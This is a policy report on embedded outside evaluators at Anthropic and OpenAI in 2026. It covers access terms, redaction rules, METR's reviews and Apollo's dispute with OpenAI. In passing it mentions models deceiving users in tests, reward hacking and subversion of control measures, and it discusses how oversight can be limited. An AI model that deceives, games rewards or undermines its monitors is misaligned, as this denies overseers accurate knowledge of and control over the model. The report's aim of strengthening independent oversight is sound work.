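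An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI laboratory with access to its systems or staff. In the autumn of 2026, the laboratories promised to admit these evaluators, then bargained with them over what the evaluators could see and say.

### The pledges and the bargaining

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Dario Amodei responded on 12 September. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Amodei promised an outside team desks, access badges and a view of Anthropic's training and safety procedures. The team could publish its key findings without editorial control from Anthropic, and could say what access it had or hadn't received. Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the plan within hours, and Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

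Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. He named METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, as a suitable evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected to the comparison with banking, arguing that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had also acknowledged that some of its people had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that hosted some laboratory staff.

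On 18 September more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter welcomed the calls for embedding evaluators, including statements by Demis Hassabis and by Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and set five conditions for embedded evaluation to be credible. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and employees of evaluators such as Transluce and METR. Those employees know what an evaluator needs, but they would also benefit from wider access and safer funding.

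The same day, Anthropic announced a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

The White House accord that the companies signed at the end of September committed them to outside assessment but left the terms open. In mid-October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly promised the opposite a month earlier.

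Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic said that METR's team had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

### What OpenAI can decide

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended). They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as the models' raw written reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

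OpenAI's say varies from step to step:

| Step | What the terms provide | OpenAI's say |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the staff | OpenAI must approve each person | Veto |
| Setting the scope | The two sides agreed to study selected alignment tests | Negotiation |
| Granting access | Transluce can request more during the pilot, and OpenAI decides | Veto |
| Doing the work | Transluce works on site, on devices OpenAI supplies, with some of its own tools | Controls the workplace |
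| Reading the draft | OpenAI receives the report before the public does | Advance sight |
| Redacting | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | Negotiation |
| Reporting on internal-only models | Transluce cannot publish the results | Veto |
| Settling disputes | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a board committee | Decides through its own bodies |

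A veto over staff lets OpenAI screen for security risks and conflicts of interest, but OpenAI could also use it to keep out a critic. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approves or declines. Reporting rejected staff in the same way, without naming them, would also be useful.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators is that a model can be dangerous before its release. Suppose Transluce finds that a released model deceives users in 2 per cent of tests and an internal one does so in 12 per cent. Transluce would be allowed to publish only the first figure.

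OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping an unreleased product secret, but that interest weakens with time. Under the extracts OpenAI published in 2025, a model stopped counting as non-public once the company released it, though testers still needed approval to publish. Transluce's terms could add a date after which Transluce may report on any internal model, even one OpenAI never releases.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see both numbers. Transluce can also take complaints directly to the committee. This is a valuable safeguard if executives want to bury a finding, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether it acted on what it read.

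Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". The two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

Reuters reported that laboratories and evaluators had discussed having laboratory employees watch the embedded teams at work. The terms that Transluce published don't mention an observer. An observer might stop someone from copying a secret, but would also learn what the evaluators suspected, and an engineer may speak less freely with a colleague in the room. Company-supplied computers could reveal some of the same information if the company records which files people open. A laboratory could instead let a security team keep those records and release them only when it suspects a leak.

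### What an employee can tell Apollo

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that keep it or its successors under control. They would ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

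*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules for Apollo's two planned reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rules for conversations are stricter. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's records, it can report the gap. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for formal confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that fact and explain how it limits the conclusions.

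It is sensible to check such a remark, because the engineer may be mistaken or may remember a different monitor. But the company it would embarrass should not be the only one able to confirm it. Apollo could print the claim, label it as unconfirmed and add OpenAI's reply. British inquiries already let people answer criticism before publication, which gives readers more information, whereas they lose information when a company refuses to attest to a claim.

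Evaluators may also struggle to talk to a laboratory's employees at all. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI has approved a list of employees to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule would discourage the sort of person who calls a mine inspector anonymously. An employee could still use a whistleblower channel, such as the one at the EU's AI Office, but would have to know that the information mattered.

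Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It also said no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

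### METR and Goodfire at OpenAI

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Under the text that Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities within that run, sample saved versions of the model and read the monitoring records. OpenAI chose the run, and chose reasonably, because a company trying to hide problems would more naturally offer a small, well-behaved model. A second assessment would test the monitors themselves, but the agreement for it was still preliminary in November.

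Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will examine the models' internals to monitor and debug training. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's staff, but will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also notes that The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check.

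OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. The biggest improvement over the 2025 contracts is that evaluators can now tell the public about the limits on their work.

### How the terms compare with the letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asked for more than OpenAI agreed to. Anthropic comes closer, mainly because of the access it gave METR. Judged on the published terms, the two companies compare with the five conditions as follows:

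| Condition in the letter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with editorial control and no other significant business with the company | Partly met: Transluce takes no payment, but Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Partly met: METR reaches its own conclusions, but Anthropic pays Accenture |
| Several organisations with different expertise, free to disagree openly | Partly met: four organisations, but a first phase limited to alignment and safeguards | Partly met: METR has moved in and disagrees openly, while other arrangements are at an earlier stage |
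| Openness about methods, findings and terms, with direct access to the board and only narrow redactions | Partly met: a board committee gets Transluce's full report, but the public gets no results on internal-only models | Partly met: METR discloses redactions, but Anthropic can redact any non-public information |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Unmet: the published terms contain no such guarantee | Unmet: the published terms contain no such guarantee |
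| The access of senior employees who do comparable work | Unmet | Largely met |

Protection from retaliation matters even while everyone is on good terms, because a laboratory can punish an evaluator without suing it, by declining the next request for access or inviting somebody else next year. The letter therefore includes a request for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Guaranteed access for a fixed term, say two years, would help for the same reason.

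The money could come from a common fund, which would avoid the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic announced it would pay Accenture but said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, which gives it some protection a small non-profit lacks. But it also earns money by helping other businesses use AI, and may not want to offend a company whose products those businesses buy.

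### Secrets worth keeping

The companies worry most that an evaluator will carry a trade secret to a rival. This concern is reasonable because an evaluator may work with competitors, as METR is doing with Anthropic and OpenAI. A secret can leak even if nobody steals a file, since someone who has seen one laboratory solve a training problem may find it hard to forget the solution while advising another.

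Reuters reported that one proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to individuals, it would limit leaks and do only modest harm. Applying it to whole organisations would do more harm, because specialists are scarce and an organisation that has seen several laboratories can notice when one has unusually weak precautions.

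Security is a separate reason for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, while other details, such as its computing resources and training methods, are commercially sensitive. A report describing exactly how to get past a filter against biological weapons would be irresponsible. The letter allows redactions for security, intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and would let companies withhold sensitive customer data.

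The disagreement is over how far these exceptions should extend. To judge a model's risk, an evaluator often needs information that the laboratory considers valuable intellectual property, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. For example, METR's most persuasive evidence of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research may be the methods that a competitor would most like to copy.

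The laboratories also have a political interest in these arrangements. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the necessary expertise, and has offered outside organisations such as Apollo as an alternative. That gives OpenAI a reason to invite credible evaluators, because a report by an obscure consultant would be unlikely to persuade Congress, but also a reason to keep control over what those evaluators see.

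### What METR published about Anthropic

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. They also received company hardware and workspace.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could still require some redactions. Both accounts are right, so an evaluator may be free to publish its conclusion that the risk is low but unable to explain why.

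METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

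On 5 November METR published two more documents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI might take over much of the work of AI research. METR had read a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive other internal data. It agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

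METR was able to publish that finding even though it was uncomfortable for Anthropic, which makes it hard to argue that METR's social ties make it useless as a check. Gyges's other objection is stronger, because METR can criticise Anthropic only for as long as Anthropic gives it access, and it cannot order the company to do anything.

The second document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to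 describe without revealing the secret.

### Does it help to publish the redactions?

Evaluators can answer their critics by pointing out that they are allowed to say what a company refused or removed. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its pilot. If it works, a company that hides bad news will draw attention to having hidden something.

How much a reader can infer from a redaction depends on how often companies redact harmless material. Imagine 100 assessments, 20 of which turned up something alarming. The companies redact the key evidence in all 20. If they also redact it in 20 of the 80 harmless cases, then half of the redacted reports conceal something alarming:

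*20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 50 per cent.*

A redaction would then be a serious warning, and a company with nothing to hide would try hard to avoid one. But if companies redact the key evidence in 72 of the 80 harmless cases, the share falls to

*20 ÷ (20 + 72) = about 22 per cent,*

which is hardly more than the 20 per cent a reader would have assumed without seeing any report. Disclosing redactions therefore works best when the rules allow few of them. A company that can remove any non-public information will always have an innocent explanation available.

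METR's assessment of Anthropic gave readers more than a list of redactions, because METR had seen the evidence and stated its conclusions, which are very useful to anyone who trusts its judgment. NPR reported that the assessment prompted calls for new regulation and concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. An honest summary can evidently inform a public debate even when most of the best evidence is missing.

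But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to put it all together. Another competent evaluator might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. Outsiders can't find out, because they have only METR's reading of the evidence and can't repeat the analysis without the secret data. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

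Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing its secrets by showing the same unredacted evidence to a second team and letting that team say whether it agrees. A government could also be the second reviewer. The EU's AI Office can request documents from the companies it regulates, and might ask for the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. Each extra reader makes a leak slightly more likely, but showing the evidence to a handful of cleared specialists is much less risky than publishing it.

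Disclosure helps even less with restrictions on access. An evaluator can list the requests that a company turned down, but can't request a document without knowing or guessing that it exists. The FAA's certification engineers had the same problem with Boeing's software. Reading internal messages and talking to people at nearby desks are good ways to find out what to ask for, so Apollo's lack of Slack access matters even though Apollo is free to disclose it.

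### Apollo's complaint

In early December, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its pilots, Apollo used its right to complain. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". In its announcement, OpenAI had promised access to selected public and unreleased models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers who could explain them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had earlier said even the announced terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

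Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo and wrote in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment", according to Faisal.

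Chen may be right about timing. OpenAI had described Apollo's work as having two stages, so work that started narrow could still broaden. But an evaluator that waits until the end to complain will be too late to do the missing work, and even three weeks of argument over access takes up a large share of four months.

Meinke's complaint quickly drew press coverage. Axios asked OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, about it, and she said that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. An outside tester could hardly have complained so openly under the 2025 contracts, which treated their own terms as confidential. But by 5 December the publicity had not led to any announced increase in access, and the two sides were still talking. OpenAI still decided whether Apollo's request was reasonable, though it was now in a public dispute with Apollo.

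The scope matters because three of the four claims Apollo agreed to assess are broad and negative. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single attempt would disprove this claim, and Apollo might find one in a small sample, but to support the claim it would need records from many models and many kinds of work. If OpenAI limits the assessment to one part of one model's training, Apollo should report what it found there and list the claim about internal use as untested.
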